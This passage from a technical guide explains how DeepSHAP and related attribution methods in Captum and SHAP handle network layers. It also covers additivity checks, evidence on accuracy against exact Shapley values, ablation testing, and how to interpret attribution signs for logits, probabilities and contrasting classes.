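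Attributions can be wrong when the code has no rule for an operation. Meta's code for Captum, for example, has a rule for squaring a number but not for cubing it, so for x³ it multiplies the ordinary gradient by the change in x. If x rises from a baseline of 0 to 2, x³ rises from 0 to 8, so x should get an attribution of 8. But the gradient at x = 2 is 3 × 2² = 12, so x gets 12 × 2 = 24.

The table shows how the June 2026 version of this code treats common parts of a network.

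| Part of the network | What Captum uses | Does the total stay right? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums, convolutions, average pooling, batch normalisation in evaluation mode | Ordinary gradient | Yes |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU | Rescale rule | Yes |
| Max pooling | Whole change goes to the largest input, from whichever run had the larger maximum | Yes |
| Softmax layer | Rescale rule for each class separately | Yes |
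| Product of two activations | Average over both orders | Yes |
| Layer normalisation, built-in LSTM and GRU layers, PyTorch's combined attention function | Ordinary gradient | Not in general |

Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. With two activations, this turns (3, 1) into (1, −1) and (1, 3) into (−1, 1). The output depends only on which activation is larger, so the gradient is practically zero at both points. If (1, 3) is the baseline and (3, 1) is the explained input, the first output rises by 2, but the ordinary gradient attributes almost none of this change to either activation. DeepLIFT was designed to fix this kind of saturation, but it needs a rule for layer normalisation to do so here.

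Whether Captum can handle a network also depends on how the network is coded. In PyTorch, a ReLU can be a layer object or a function call. Captum's rules originally covered only layer objects, but by June 2026 the code also handled many common function calls. Captum stops with an error if a network uses the same nonlinear layer object twice, because it stores only one set of activations per object. Giving each step its own ReLU object avoids the error without retraining, since a ReLU has no weights.

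Captum cannot access the sigmoid and tanh steps inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM and GRU layers, which process sequences. The documentation suggests building custom versions that expose these steps. Similarly, Captum has rules for the matrix products and softmax in attention, but not for the PyTorch function that combines them into one call.

DeepExplainer prints a warning when it doesn't recognise a PyTorch layer. In the forum thread *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*, a user got this warning for Flatten and AdaptiveMaxPool2d. The warning for AdaptiveMaxPool2d is more serious, because that layer picks out maximums and needs a DeepSHAP rule in place of the ordinary gradient. Flatten only rearranges numbers, so its ordinary gradient is correct. SHAP added support for Flatten in version 0.49.0, so the same network may produce different warnings in different versions. DeepExplainer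 can also stop with an error, as a user reports for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, in *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch*. The error occurs because one of the network's operations overwrites its own input in memory.

### Reading the additivity check

Captum and tangermeme call the error in the total the convergence delta. For an explained input x and one baseline b, it is

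δ = Σᵢ φᵢ − [ f(x) − f(b) ]

DeepExplainer checks additivity unless the user turns this off. Captum calculates the deltas only on request, while tangermeme always checks them and warns if they are too large. Both calculate a delta for each baseline. This is a stricter test than checking only the average attributions, where errors of +0.5 for one baseline and −0.5 for another could cancel.

The total is rarely exact because computers round numbers. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* compares the deltas for a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, they were at most about 0.0000002 on a CPU and 0.0001 on a GPU. With 64-bit numbers, they were below 10⁻¹⁵ on both. As a rough guide, rounding usually gives deltas of 0.001 or less, while deltas routinely above 0.01 suggest a missing rule.

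These thresholds depend on the scale of the output. A delta of 0.0001 is negligible when predictions are above 0.1, but a delta of 0.00001 is a problem when predictions are about that small. If the cause of a large delta is unclear, we can rerun a few inputs on a CPU or with 64-bit numbers, which will shrink rounding errors but not the error from a missing rule. For comparison, switching off the ReLU rule in another DNA network produced deltas of about 2 to 12.

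The example output in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* includes deltas of up to 0.029 for a tiny network of weighted sums and ReLUs. Captum has the right rules for every step in such a network, so the deltas should be close to zero, and these figures are not a good guide to what is normal.

A failed check can matter even when the attributions look sensible. The GATA2 network also predicts a profile of binding along the DNA. To explain this profile, the tangermeme comparison reduced it to one number by multiplying each logit by its softmax probability and summing the results. The library had no rule for the multiplication layer, and the deltas ranged from about 0.66 to 1.40. The attributions still highlighted the GATA2 motif, but they were too large. For a weaker version of the motif, they showed a signal that disappeared once the layer had a rule. The original attributions had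 therefore suggested binding in a sequence for which the network predicted no clear peak. Captum produced the same faulty values without a warning.

Captum's deltas can also be far from zero when nothing is wrong with the attributions. Attributions for DNA models often need a correction because each position can hold only one letter. When the comparison applied this correction through Captum, the deltas were between about −2.3 and −3.8, even though the attributions matched tangermeme's. Captum computed the deltas after the correction, which changes the sum of the attributions by design.

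Passing the check means only that the total is right. DeepSHAP gave a wrong sign in the earlier example network even though the total was right, and Captum's softmax rule can cause the same error. Suppose two classes have logits of (0, 0) for the baseline and (1, 3) for the explained input. The probability of the first class falls from 0.5 to about 0.12, a change of −0.38. Raising the first logit increases this probability and raising the second lowers it, so their exact Shapley values are about +0.15 and −0.53. But Captum's rule compares each probability only with its own logit, so it gives the first logit all of the −0.38 and the second nothing. The total is right, but the first logit has the wrong sign, and this error passes back to the features. Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids the softmax step.

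### Transformers and additive explanations

Transformers raise a further question, about whether a single number per word can describe what the network does. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, studied transformers that classify text. An additive model would give each token (a word or part of a word) a fixed weight and add the weights up:

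F(t₁, …, t_n) = b + w(t₁) + … + w(t_n)

Here F is the difference between the logits of two classes, and b is a constant. Leemann and colleagues proved that a transformer can't compute such a function for texts of every length, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

The proof uses a text that repeats one token. Attention replaces a token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from the text, with weights that add up to 1. If all the vectors are the same, their average doesn't depend on how many there are. The output therefore stays constant as the text gets longer, whereas an additive model would add w for each repetition. The same argument works for any number of layers.

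The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which real transformers use to represent each token's position. With them, a transformer could in principle distinguish texts of different lengths, but Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't learn the necessary correction. They tested this by training BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, three language models with positional embeddings, on artificial texts whose correct output was a sum of word weights. When they repeated the word "perfect", the models' outputs barely changed. Simple ReLU networks, however, learned the sum fairly well.

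SHAP values exist for transformers, because Shapley's formula works for any value function, but they can fail to predict what happens when tokens are removed. Suppose a transformer outputs 2 for "perfect" and 2 for "perfect perfect", and we set the value of an empty text to 0. Each word in the longer text has a Shapley value of 1, but deleting either one leaves the output at 2. Any model with interactions can behave this way, as the sickness score did. The theorem shows that transformers can't avoid interactions across texts of varying length.

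The result applies less directly to DeepSHAP, which compares inputs of the same length. At a fixed length, a transformer could be additive if it gave every token equal attention, because the average it computed would be a sum divided by a constant. A trained transformer, however, usually gives tokens different amounts of attention depending on the text.

SHAP values can still be useful for ranking tokens. Leemann and colleagues deleted tokens from film reviews in the order given by each method and scored how well the ranking identified the important ones (lower is better). Across the three language models, SHAP averaged 0.032, tying for best with one version of their own method, SLALOM. SLALOM gives each token two numbers, one for its effect in isolation and one for its weight relative to other tokens. It was better at predicting the output after random deletions, with up to 70% less error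 than its closest competitor. The ranking test used SHAP values estimated by sampling, so it doesn't show how well DeepSHAP would rank the tokens.

### When to use expected gradients instead

If a network contains layers that DeepSHAP has no rules for, the usual substitute is expected gradients, which needs only ordinary gradients. SHAP provides it as GradientExplainer. It extends integrated gradients from one baseline to a background set:

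φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at b + α(x − b) ]

The average is over random baselines b and random values of α between 0 and 1, where α sets the point on the line from b to the explained input at which the gradient is computed. For the function x³ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the average gradient is 4. Multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives the correct attribution of 8.

GradientExplainer estimates attributions from 200 samples by default, so they usually don't add up exactly even when nothing is wrong. With only two samples, at α = 0.2 and 0.9, the cube's attribution would be 10.2. More samples should reduce the error in the total. GradientExplainer can report the variance of its estimates, but it has no option for checking additivity, so the user has to compare the totals separately. Captum's version, GradientShap, also adds random noise to the explained input.

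Expected gradients avoids the problem of missing rules but, like integrated gradients in the minimum network, it doesn't generally give exact SHAP values. It may also rank words in a transformer poorly, because integrated gradients, which it extends, did worse than SHAP in Leemann and colleagues' deletion test, averaging 0.502 compared with 0.032.

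## How closely do DeepSHAP values match exact Shapley values and the network's behaviour?

DeepSHAP values can mislead in two ways. They can differ from the exact Shapley values, because DeepSHAP chains together attributions computed for single units. They can also misrepresent how the network's output would change if a feature changed, and so can exact Shapley values. In the sickness score, for example, both symptoms have positive exact values, but removing either one raises the score. The exact values would therefore do badly in a test that removes the highest-ranked feature and checks whether the score falls. Researchers need separate tests for the two problems.

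### Measuring the error

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) made the first broad comparison. It introduced DASP, the method that passes distributions of activations through a network, and compared it with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and several sampling methods on three networks. All the methods used a baseline of zeros. With that baseline, DeepSHAP is the same as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, so the paper did not test it separately.

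The first network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from a person's age, gender and 16 measurements of their voice. With only 18 features, the researchers could compute exact Shapley values for 100 test inputs, which took 262,144 runs of the network per input. The second network searched 200-letter DNA sequences for motifs, in the same kind of test that Shrikumar and colleagues had used for DeepLIFT. The third classified 784-pixel handwritten digits. These two networks had too many features for an exact calculation, so the researchers sampled feature orders at random until the averages settled. This took about four hours for 50 digits.

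They scored each method by its root mean squared error and by how well its ranking of the features matched the true ranking. DASP was more accurate than every version of DeepLIFT on all three networks, even when it used only a few coalition sizes. Sampling became more accurate than DASP only with many more runs of the network. On the DNA task, the best backward-pass method was the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel that Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended. They had based their recommendation on which motifs the attributions picked out, so this result was separate evidence for it.

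Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, printed error figures for DeepSHAP itself. They were testing ShapNets, the networks built from units with only a few inputs each. Their error measure is

error = Σᵢ |estimateᵢ − φᵢ| / ( M × Σᵢ φᵢ )

This is the average error per feature, as a fraction of the total divided among the features. For classifiers, the error is averaged over the classes, with more weight on those to which the network assigned higher probabilities. The table shows the average errors for trained networks.

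| Data and type of ShapNet | Features | DeepSHAP | Kernel SHAP, 77 samples | Kernel SHAP, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, deep | 16 | 3.71 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| Synthetic, shallow | 16 | 3.88 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| Yeast proteins, deep | 8 | 0.307 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Yeast proteins, shallow | 8 | 0.516 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Breast cancer, deep | 30 | 0.120 | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Breast cancer, shallow | 30 | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

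The typical error of 0.307 is large, more than twice the 0.125 that each feature would get if eight features shared the total equally. Kernel SHAP was more accurate in every row, even with 77 samples. Its default setting is exact for the yeast data because it takes more samples than the 256 possible coalitions. For the other data sets, the "true" values came from Kernel SHAP with 65,536 samples, which may have favoured Kernel SHAP a little.

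These figures may not be typical of DeepSHAP. The error measure divides by the sum of the Shapley values, so it becomes huge when positive and negative values nearly cancel. On untrained deep ShapNets, for example, Kernel SHAP's average error rose from 1,420 with 77 samples to 213,000 with its default of about 2,000, although more samples should make it more accurate.

The errors on the synthetic data are also suspiciously large. The networks were learning a sum of squares plus the product of all 16 features, each between −0.5 and 0.5. That product is never larger than about 0.00002, so the target is almost additive, with little interaction to divide among the features. A network can still mix features internally, but an average error of nearly four times the total suggests another problem. ShapNets have an unusual structure, and the software may not have handled every step correctly.

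In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also erased pixels from handwritten digits to turn one digit into another, choosing the pixels by their attributions. They used the same baselines for DeepSHAP and for DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. These are two programs for the same method, so they should have performed about equally. Both did worse than the ShapNet's own explanations, but DeepSHAP's shortfall was much more pronounced. For turning a 9 into a 1, the t-statistic for the shortfall was 119 for DeepSHAP and 29 for DeepLIFT. This difference is more likely to come from the software than from the mathematics.

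In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite both papers to conclude that DeepLIFT has a higher bias than DASP or ShapNets but supports more types of layers. The developers of a competing method made each comparison. The direction of the result is still believable because small networks worked out by hand show the same bias, but the size of the error on an ordinary large network is uncertain.

DeepSHAP is also only modestly faster when there are few features. Wang and colleagues timed 1,000 explanations of networks with 16 features on a CPU. For a deep ShapNet, DeepSHAP took 46 seconds and Kernel SHAP with 77 samples took 73. For one ordinary network, DeepSHAP took 83 seconds and Kernel SHAP took 202. For another, they took 8.6 and 13.5 seconds. With so few features, sampling seems the better choice. DeepSHAP is more attractive with hundreds or thousands of features, because sampling then needs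 far more runs.

### Exact values for more networks

To measure DeepSHAP's error properly, we need exact Shapley values for networks that people use. Computing these values is hard in general, but recent work has found exceptions.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. They proved that the time needed to compute exact SHAP values grows polynomially with the size of the network if its width (the number of units per layer) is fixed. The problem stays hard even when the number of layers is fixed, if the width can grow.

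We can see roughly why width matters by counting cases. The output of each first-layer unit depends only on whether enough of its inputs have the right sign, so we can go through the M features one at a time and store just a running count for each unit, between 0 and M. With three units and 100 features, there are at most 101³ combinations of counts, or about a million, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions. Each extra unit multiplies the number of combinations by 101, so the method soon becomes impractical for wide layers. Marzouk and colleagues show that limiting the count needed for each unit, as well as the width, makes the problem manageable even for very large networks.

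Their proofs translate the network into a tensor network, which represents an enormous table of numbers as a set of small connected arrays. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) instead trains a tensor network to approximate the original model near the explained input, then computes Shapley values from it. These values are exact only for the approximation, so any difference between the two models becomes an error in the explanation. On small regression problems, this method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling at similar accuracy.

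In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute exact interventional SHAP values for general neural networks. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, finds a lower and an upper bound on each value and narrows the gap between them. It uses techniques from neural network verification, which proves limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs.

Suppose these techniques prove that adding feature i always changes the output by between 0 and 2, whatever else is known. The SHAP value of i then also lies between 0 and 2. VeriSHAP next splits the coalitions into those that contain some other feature j and those that don't. Each half has a total Shapley weight of ½, because j comes before i in half of all orders. If the change is exactly 2 whenever j is known, and between 0 and 1 otherwise, the SHAP value lies between ½(2) + ½(0) = 1 and ½(2) + ½(1) = 1.5. VeriSHAP then continues splitting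 only the second half, because the first half's contribution is already exact. In the worst case it checks every coalition, but it can stop early if the network behaves linearly over large groups of them.

The table compares VeriSHAP with a program from the SHAP library that evaluates every coalition. The times are medians over ten inputs, with 100 baselines and a 600-second limit.

| Data set | Features | Every coalition | VeriSHAP, exact | VeriSHAP, within 10% of the output |
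|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 20 s | 16 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | Out of memory | 25 s | 17 s |
| Cars | 25 | Out of memory | 316 s | 81 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Out of memory | Not finished | 49 s |
| Sonar | 60 | Out of memory | Not finished | 13 s |

The number of features is a poor predictor of VeriSHAP's running time. VeriSHAP failed to find tight bounds for three data sets with 28, 56 and 58 features, but found exact values in 34 seconds for a picture of a handwritten digit divided into 64 squares. It could do this despite more than 10¹⁹ coalitions because the network's output was the same for many of them. On the mushroom data, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of weights in the network, probably because the larger networks had learned similar functions to the smaller ones.

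Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to test sampling methods. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, as in earlier tests on smaller problems. TreeMSR, a newer method, was accurate on some data sets and poor on others, which was not obvious from tests on tree models. They did not test DeepSHAP, but the same approach would work for it. Testing it on ordinary ReLU networks with 20 to 60 features would avoid the doubts about the ShapNet figures.

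### How an ablation test works

For larger networks, researchers mostly use ablation tests. They replace the features with the strongest attributions, one after another, and measure how the output changes. If the attributions are good, replacing the most positive features should lower the output quickly, and replacing the most negative ones should raise it quickly.

The test doesn't require exact Shapley values, so it works on networks of any size. But its result depends on the replacement values, which can favour one method over another. Take the model f = x₁ + x₂ and the input (5, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), the exact SHAP values are 5 and 3, so x₁ ranks first. With a baseline of (4, 0), they are 1 and 3, so x₂ ranks first. If the test uses (0, 0) as its replacement, removing x₁ lowers the output by 5 and removing x₂ lowers it by 3, so the first explanation scores better. If the test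 uses (4, 0), the drops are 1 and 3, so the second explanation scores better. Both explanations are exact, but the test gives the better score to the one whose baseline matches its replacement values.

This is a problem for comparisons between methods with different baselines, such as the earlier test of background sets for older men. Giving every method the same baselines removes the unfairness, but the result still applies only to those baselines. Ablation, like splicing, also creates unrealistic inputs, so the output may change because the altered input is unlike the network's training data.

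Testing only the positive or only the negative attributions can also miss serious errors. In the network f = 0.9 i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), DeepSHAP gave the two inputs −0.3 and +1.0, when the exact values were +0.2 and +0.5. Both explanations rank i₂ highest, so a test that removes the most positive feature scores them equally, with the output falling from 0.7 to −0.3. The error shows up only when we remove i₁, because the output falls even though i₁ has a negative DeepSHAP value. Relying on the signs therefore requires checking the negative attributions separately.

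### The 2022 tests on digits and credit risk

Chen and colleagues used ablation tests to evaluate G-DeepSHAP, the version of DeepSHAP for chains of different models. They compared it with Kernel SHAP, LIME and IME, which estimates Shapley values by random sampling. These three methods use only a model's outputs, so they can explain any chain of models if the user has access to the whole chain.

In the first test, a convolutional network turned pictures of handwritten digits into features, and a set of decision trees used those features to recognise zeros with 99.8% accuracy. Chen and colleagues replaced the top 10% of positive pixels and, separately, the top 10% of negative ones. They repeated the test 20 times, with five randomly chosen pictures each time. For both positive and negative pixels, G-DeepSHAP did better than Kernel SHAP and LIME and about as well as IME. It was roughly ten times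 faster than Kernel SHAP, the next fastest method.

The second test used the chain of home-equity loan models, in which a neural network produced the credit score and sets of decision trees produced the fraud score and the bank's prediction. Chen and colleagues explained 1,000 applications using 100 baselines, then replaced the five features, out of 22, with the most positive or most negative attributions. G-DeepSHAP was competitive with the best methods, Kernel SHAP and IME, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It did much better than LIME on the ablation tests and was about ten times faster.

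The third test explained the errors of a model that predicts deaths, and G-DeepSHAP was about 100 times faster than the other three methods. It had the best result for negative attributions and was close to the best for positive ones. That model consisted entirely of decision trees, so the test provides little evidence about neural networks. The other two tests only partly concern neural networks, because G-DeepSHAP uses exact SHAP values for the trees in those models. They show that its attributions can be useful for ranking features when sampling is too slow, but not that the individual values are accurate, since many different sets of values produce the same ranking.

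For networks on their own, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by CXPlain's developers, whose method trains a second model to produce explanations. In ablation tests on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, DeepSHAP with several baselines was fast and did well. They also found that it did well on networks with random weights. This is reassuring, because an explanation should describe what a network computes even if its predictions are useless.

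### Does the explanation use the whole network?

An explanation from a backward-pass method should also depend on every layer, so changing the last few layers enough to alter the network's decisions should change the explanation too. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested this in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) and found that the explanations from many methods with modified backward passes hardly depended on the later layers. DeepLIFT was the exception, which Chen and colleagues call particularly significant for methods based on the Rescale rule.

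A made-up example shows how the later layers can end up having little effect on the explanation. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes its credit down with a weight of 2 to the unit directly below and 1 to the other. If we start with one unit of credit at the output for "cat", written (1, 0), the credit is (2, 1) after one layer, (5, 4) after two and (14, 13) after three. Starting from "dog", (0, 1), we end with (13, 14). The two explanations are almost the same, although they are for different classes, and each extra layer of positive weights makes them more alike.

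Methods that discard negative contributions are prone to this problem. If we change the weight of 1 to −1, "cat" ends with (14, −13) and "dog" with (−13, 14), so the two explanations have opposite signs. DeepLIFT keeps negative contributions, which helps it tell the classes apart. Passing this test is necessary but doesn't guarantee correct signs. In the small network with only one hidden unit, DeepSHAP used every weight and still gave i₁ the wrong sign.

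### When explanation methods disagree

People often run two or three attribution methods on the same prediction and hope that they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and others compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients but not DeepSHAP, and found that the methods often disagreed.

One of their measures is sign agreement, the fraction of the k features with the largest absolute attributions that appear in both methods' lists with the same sign. For the exact and DeepSHAP values of the small network above, sign agreement is 1 if k = 1, because both methods give i₂ the largest attribution and a positive sign. It falls to ½ if k = 2, because the methods give i₁ different signs. Signs further down the list may therefore be unreliable even when the score for the top few features is high.

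Disagreement between two methods does not show which one is wrong. Both can be exact and still differ because they use different baselines or value functions. Approximations can also agree because they share an error, as DeepSHAP and integrated gradients do in the minimum network.

### Should we want the exact values?

In *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024), Huang and Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead us about which features matter. They define relevance logically. A set of features guarantees the model's prediction if no change to the other features can alter it while those in the set keep their values. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

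The following made-up model shows the conflict. It has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We want to explain the output of 1 for the input (1, 1). Whenever x₁ is 1, the output is 1, whatever x₂ is. The value of x₂ alone doesn't guarantee the output, so x₂ is irrelevant to the explanation.

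The average output is 1.5. If we know only that x₁ = 1, the average is 1, and if we know only that x₂ = 1, it is 0.5. The SHAP values are therefore

φ₁ = ½(1 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0

φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.5

The only relevant feature gets zero, and the irrelevant one gets the whole difference from the average. A version of DeepSHAP with no approximation error would give the same result.

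An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero SHAP value even in a very ordinary model. Suppose the output is 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 0), x₁ again guarantees the output, so x₂ is irrelevant. The SHAP values are +0.375 for x₁ and −0.125 for x₂.

A better reply is that the logical definition identifies which features are enough to fix the output at its present value, whereas SHAP divides the output's difference from the average among the features. x₂ does affect the output for half of the inputs in that average. On this view, −0.5 is correct, but it does not mean that x₂ matters for this input now that x₁ is known.

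The zero for x₁ is an average over four baselines, two of which give values that cancel. x₁ has a Shapley value of −1 compared with (0, 0) and +1 compared with (0, 1). The other two baselines already have x₁ = 1, so its value is zero for both. DeepSHAP computes attributions for each baseline before averaging them, so a user can check how much they vary, though each one may contain DeepSHAP's own error.

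Another response is to keep Shapley's formula and change the value function, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva proposed in 2025. For example, v(S) can be 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. In the model above, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, which matches the logical definition. However, no feature can get a negative value, because adding a feature to a set never destroys a guarantee. The explanation therefore no longer shows which features pushed the output up and which pushed it down.

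## What does a positive or negative value mean for a class or an action?

A positive SHAP value means that replacing a feature's values in the background set with its value in the explained input raised the chosen output on average. The average covers every baseline in the set and every order of adding the features. A negative value means that the replacement lowered the output on average.

The sign therefore depends on a comparison, and it can reverse if we change the background set or the output being explained. It also describes only one feature's contribution, which can be positive even when the output is below the base value, if other features outweigh it. With DeepSHAP, approximation error can also reverse the sign, as it did for i₁ in the network f = 0.9 i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂).

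### What can reverse the sign

The sign of a SHAP value depends on the baseline. For a model with one feature, the SHAP value is the output for the explained input minus the output for the baseline. If f(x) = 2x and x = 5, the value is 10 − 6 = +4 with a baseline of 3 and 10 − 16 = −6 with a baseline of 8. Similarly, an income of $50,000 might raise a loan applicant's score if the background set is students and lower it if the background set is surgeons.

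The sign of a SHAP value can also differ from the sign of the slope. The function f(x) = −(x − 3)² is highest at x = 3. At x = 4 the output is −1, and at a baseline of 0 it is −9, so the SHAP value is +8. But the slope at x = 4 is −2, so raising x a little would lower the output. If x were the dose of a drug and f the patient's health, the +8 would mean that a dose of 4 is much better than none, even though a higher dose would make the patient worse.

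If a bank explains the probability of default instead of the probability of repayment, every sign reverses. If the output is the model's loss, a positive value means the feature made the prediction worse.

The sign of a feature's value doesn't determine the sign of its attribution. For f(x) = 2x, an input of −1 with a baseline of −3 gets an attribution of +4, because the output rises from −6 at the baseline to −2 at the input.

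The SHAP library uses red and blue in two ways, which can add to the confusion. In its image plots and bar charts, red marks positive attributions and blue marks negative ones. In a summary plot, each dot is one explained input. Its horizontal position shows the attribution, and its colour shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. A blue dot to the right of zero means that a low feature value got a positive attribution. For the drug, with a baseline of 0 and doses from 0 to 8, the purple dots for doses near 3 would be furthest to the right. The reddest dots would be on the left, because a dose of 8 has an attribution of −16.

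### Logits, log-odds and probabilities

A network with two classes often has a single logit z, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This makes z the log-odds of the class, log(p / (1 − p)). An attribution of +0.7 to z multiplies the odds by exp(0.7), or about 2, whatever the odds were before. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.67, but raises 0.98 only to 0.99.

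Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the logit rather than the probability. In their example, the probability is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. The probability is almost exactly 1 at both (50, 0) and (100, 100), but x₁'s attribution is 0.5 at the first input and only 0.25 at the second, where it shares the rise with x₂. Its contribution to the probability halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles. This would mislead someone comparing the strength of the evidence across inputs, but it makes sense for someone interested in the probability itself, since either feature alone would have been enough to bring it close to 1.

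With softmax, a single logit is harder to interpret, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that number depends on the input. Suppose we add 10x₁ to every logit of a network. The probabilities stay the same, and so does the usual training loss, which depends on the logits only through softmax. But the attribution of x₁ for every class goes up by 10 times the difference between x₁ and its baseline, which could turn a negative value into a positive one. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the same point about gradients.

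Shrikumar and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting the feature's average attribution over all n classes:

C′(xᵢ → z_c) = C(xᵢ → z_c) − (1/n) × Σ_k C(xᵢ → z_k)

Anything added equally to all the logits then cancels out.

Users don't always know whether they are explaining logits or probabilities. According to Wang and Wang in *Why Not Other Classes?*, PyTorch classifiers usually stop at the logits, so people often apply methods designed for probabilities to logits. SHAP's PyTorch example uses a digit network that ends in softmax, so its ten maps for each picture explain probabilities. If the softmax layer were removed, the same code would produce maps that explain logits.

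### One feature and three actions

Suppose an agent chooses among three actions, and only one feature differs between the explained input and the baseline. Changing that feature from its baseline value moves the logits from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 3, 1), so SHAP attributes the whole change to it.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attribution | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Mean-centred attribution | 0 | +1 | −1 |
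| Probability for the baseline | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability for the explained input | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Probability attribution | −0.089 | +0.332 | −0.243 |

For action 1, the feature's value is positive for the logit, zero for the centred logit and negative for the probability. All three are correct. The feature raised action 1's logit by exactly the average amount but raised action 2's by more, so the probability of action 2 rose and the probabilities of the other two actions fell.

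To see why a centred value of zero can go with a falling probability, write Δz_c for the change in the logit of option c. The new probability is

p_c(new) = p_c × exp(Δz_c) / Σ_k p_k exp(Δz_k)

The probability of option c rises only if exp(Δz_c) is larger than the average in the denominator, which weights each option's exponential by its old probability. For action 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and the average is 10.06, so the probability falls. Centring gives action 1 a value of zero because its increase of 2 equals the plain average of 2, 3 and 1. Softmax averages the exponentials instead, so the largest increase has more influence.

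The effect also depends on the starting probabilities. If they had been 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the weighted average would have been 7.26, and the same change in the logits would have raised the probability of action 1 from 0.600 to 0.611. In a network with many features, the starting probabilities depend on which features came earlier in the order. The same feature can therefore raise a probability in some orders and lower it in others, even if it always adds the same amounts to the logits.

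The probability attributions in the table add up to zero. This holds for exact SHAP values of any feature in any softmax network. Let v_c(S) be the probability of option c when only the features in S are known. The probabilities add up to 1 for every coalition, so

Σ_c [ v_c(S ∪ {i}) − v_c(S) ] = 1 − 1 = 0

A feature's Shapley value for a class probability is a weighted average of the changes in that probability when the feature is added. Class probabilities sum to 1, so these changes sum to zero across classes. The weights are the same for every class, so the Shapley values also sum to zero, Σ_c φᵢ(p_c) = 0. With two classes, a feature's values are equal and opposite, such as +0.2 and −0.2, so a plot for the second class adds no information. Logit attributions don't have to sum to zero across classes, so a feature can have a positive value for every class.

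DeepSHAP can break this rule. In the earlier two-class example, Captum's softmax rule gave the first logit an attribution of −0.38 for the probability of the first class but 0 for the probability of the second. Adding up each feature's attributions over the classes would reveal this error, which the ordinary additivity check misses.

### Why this option and not that one?

Often the question is why the network preferred one option to another. A contrastive attribution answers it by explaining the difference between two logits, z_a − z_b. For any coalition, the value function of this difference is v_a(S) − v_b(S). Putting it into the Shapley formula and separating the terms gives

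φᵢ(z_a − z_b) = φᵢ(z_a) − φᵢ(z_b)

To attribute the difference between the outputs for options a and b, we can subtract b's attributions from a's, provided that both use the same background set. This also works for DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule, because its backward pass only multiplies and adds. Starting that pass with +1 at option a and −1 at option b gives the attributions for the difference directly.

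The result is the feature's contribution to the log-odds of a over b, because z_a − z_b equals log(p_a / p_b). In the three-action example, the feature gets 3 − 2 = +1 for action 2 over action 1, so it multiplied those odds by e, or about 2.72. It also gets +1 for action 1 over action 3. The feature's value therefore supports action 1 against action 3 but counts against it relative to action 2, which neither +2 nor 0 shows.

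With many options, someone has to choose the comparison. Wang and Wang describe three choices. A mean contrast subtracts the average attribution of all the other classes. Apart from a constant factor of n/(n − 1), this is the same as DeepLIFT's centring. A max contrast subtracts only the attribution of the strongest rival. Their own weighted contrast gives each rival s of the target class t a weight based on its probability:

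φᵢ(z_t) − Σ_{s≠t} α_s φᵢ(z_s), where α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t)

This is closely related to explaining the probability. Differentiating softmax gives

∂p_t/∂xᵢ = p_t (1 − p_t) × [ ∂z_t/∂xᵢ − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∂z_s/∂xᵢ ]

The factor in front is positive and the same for every feature, so for gradients, the weighted contrast has the same signs and ranking as the gradient of the probability.

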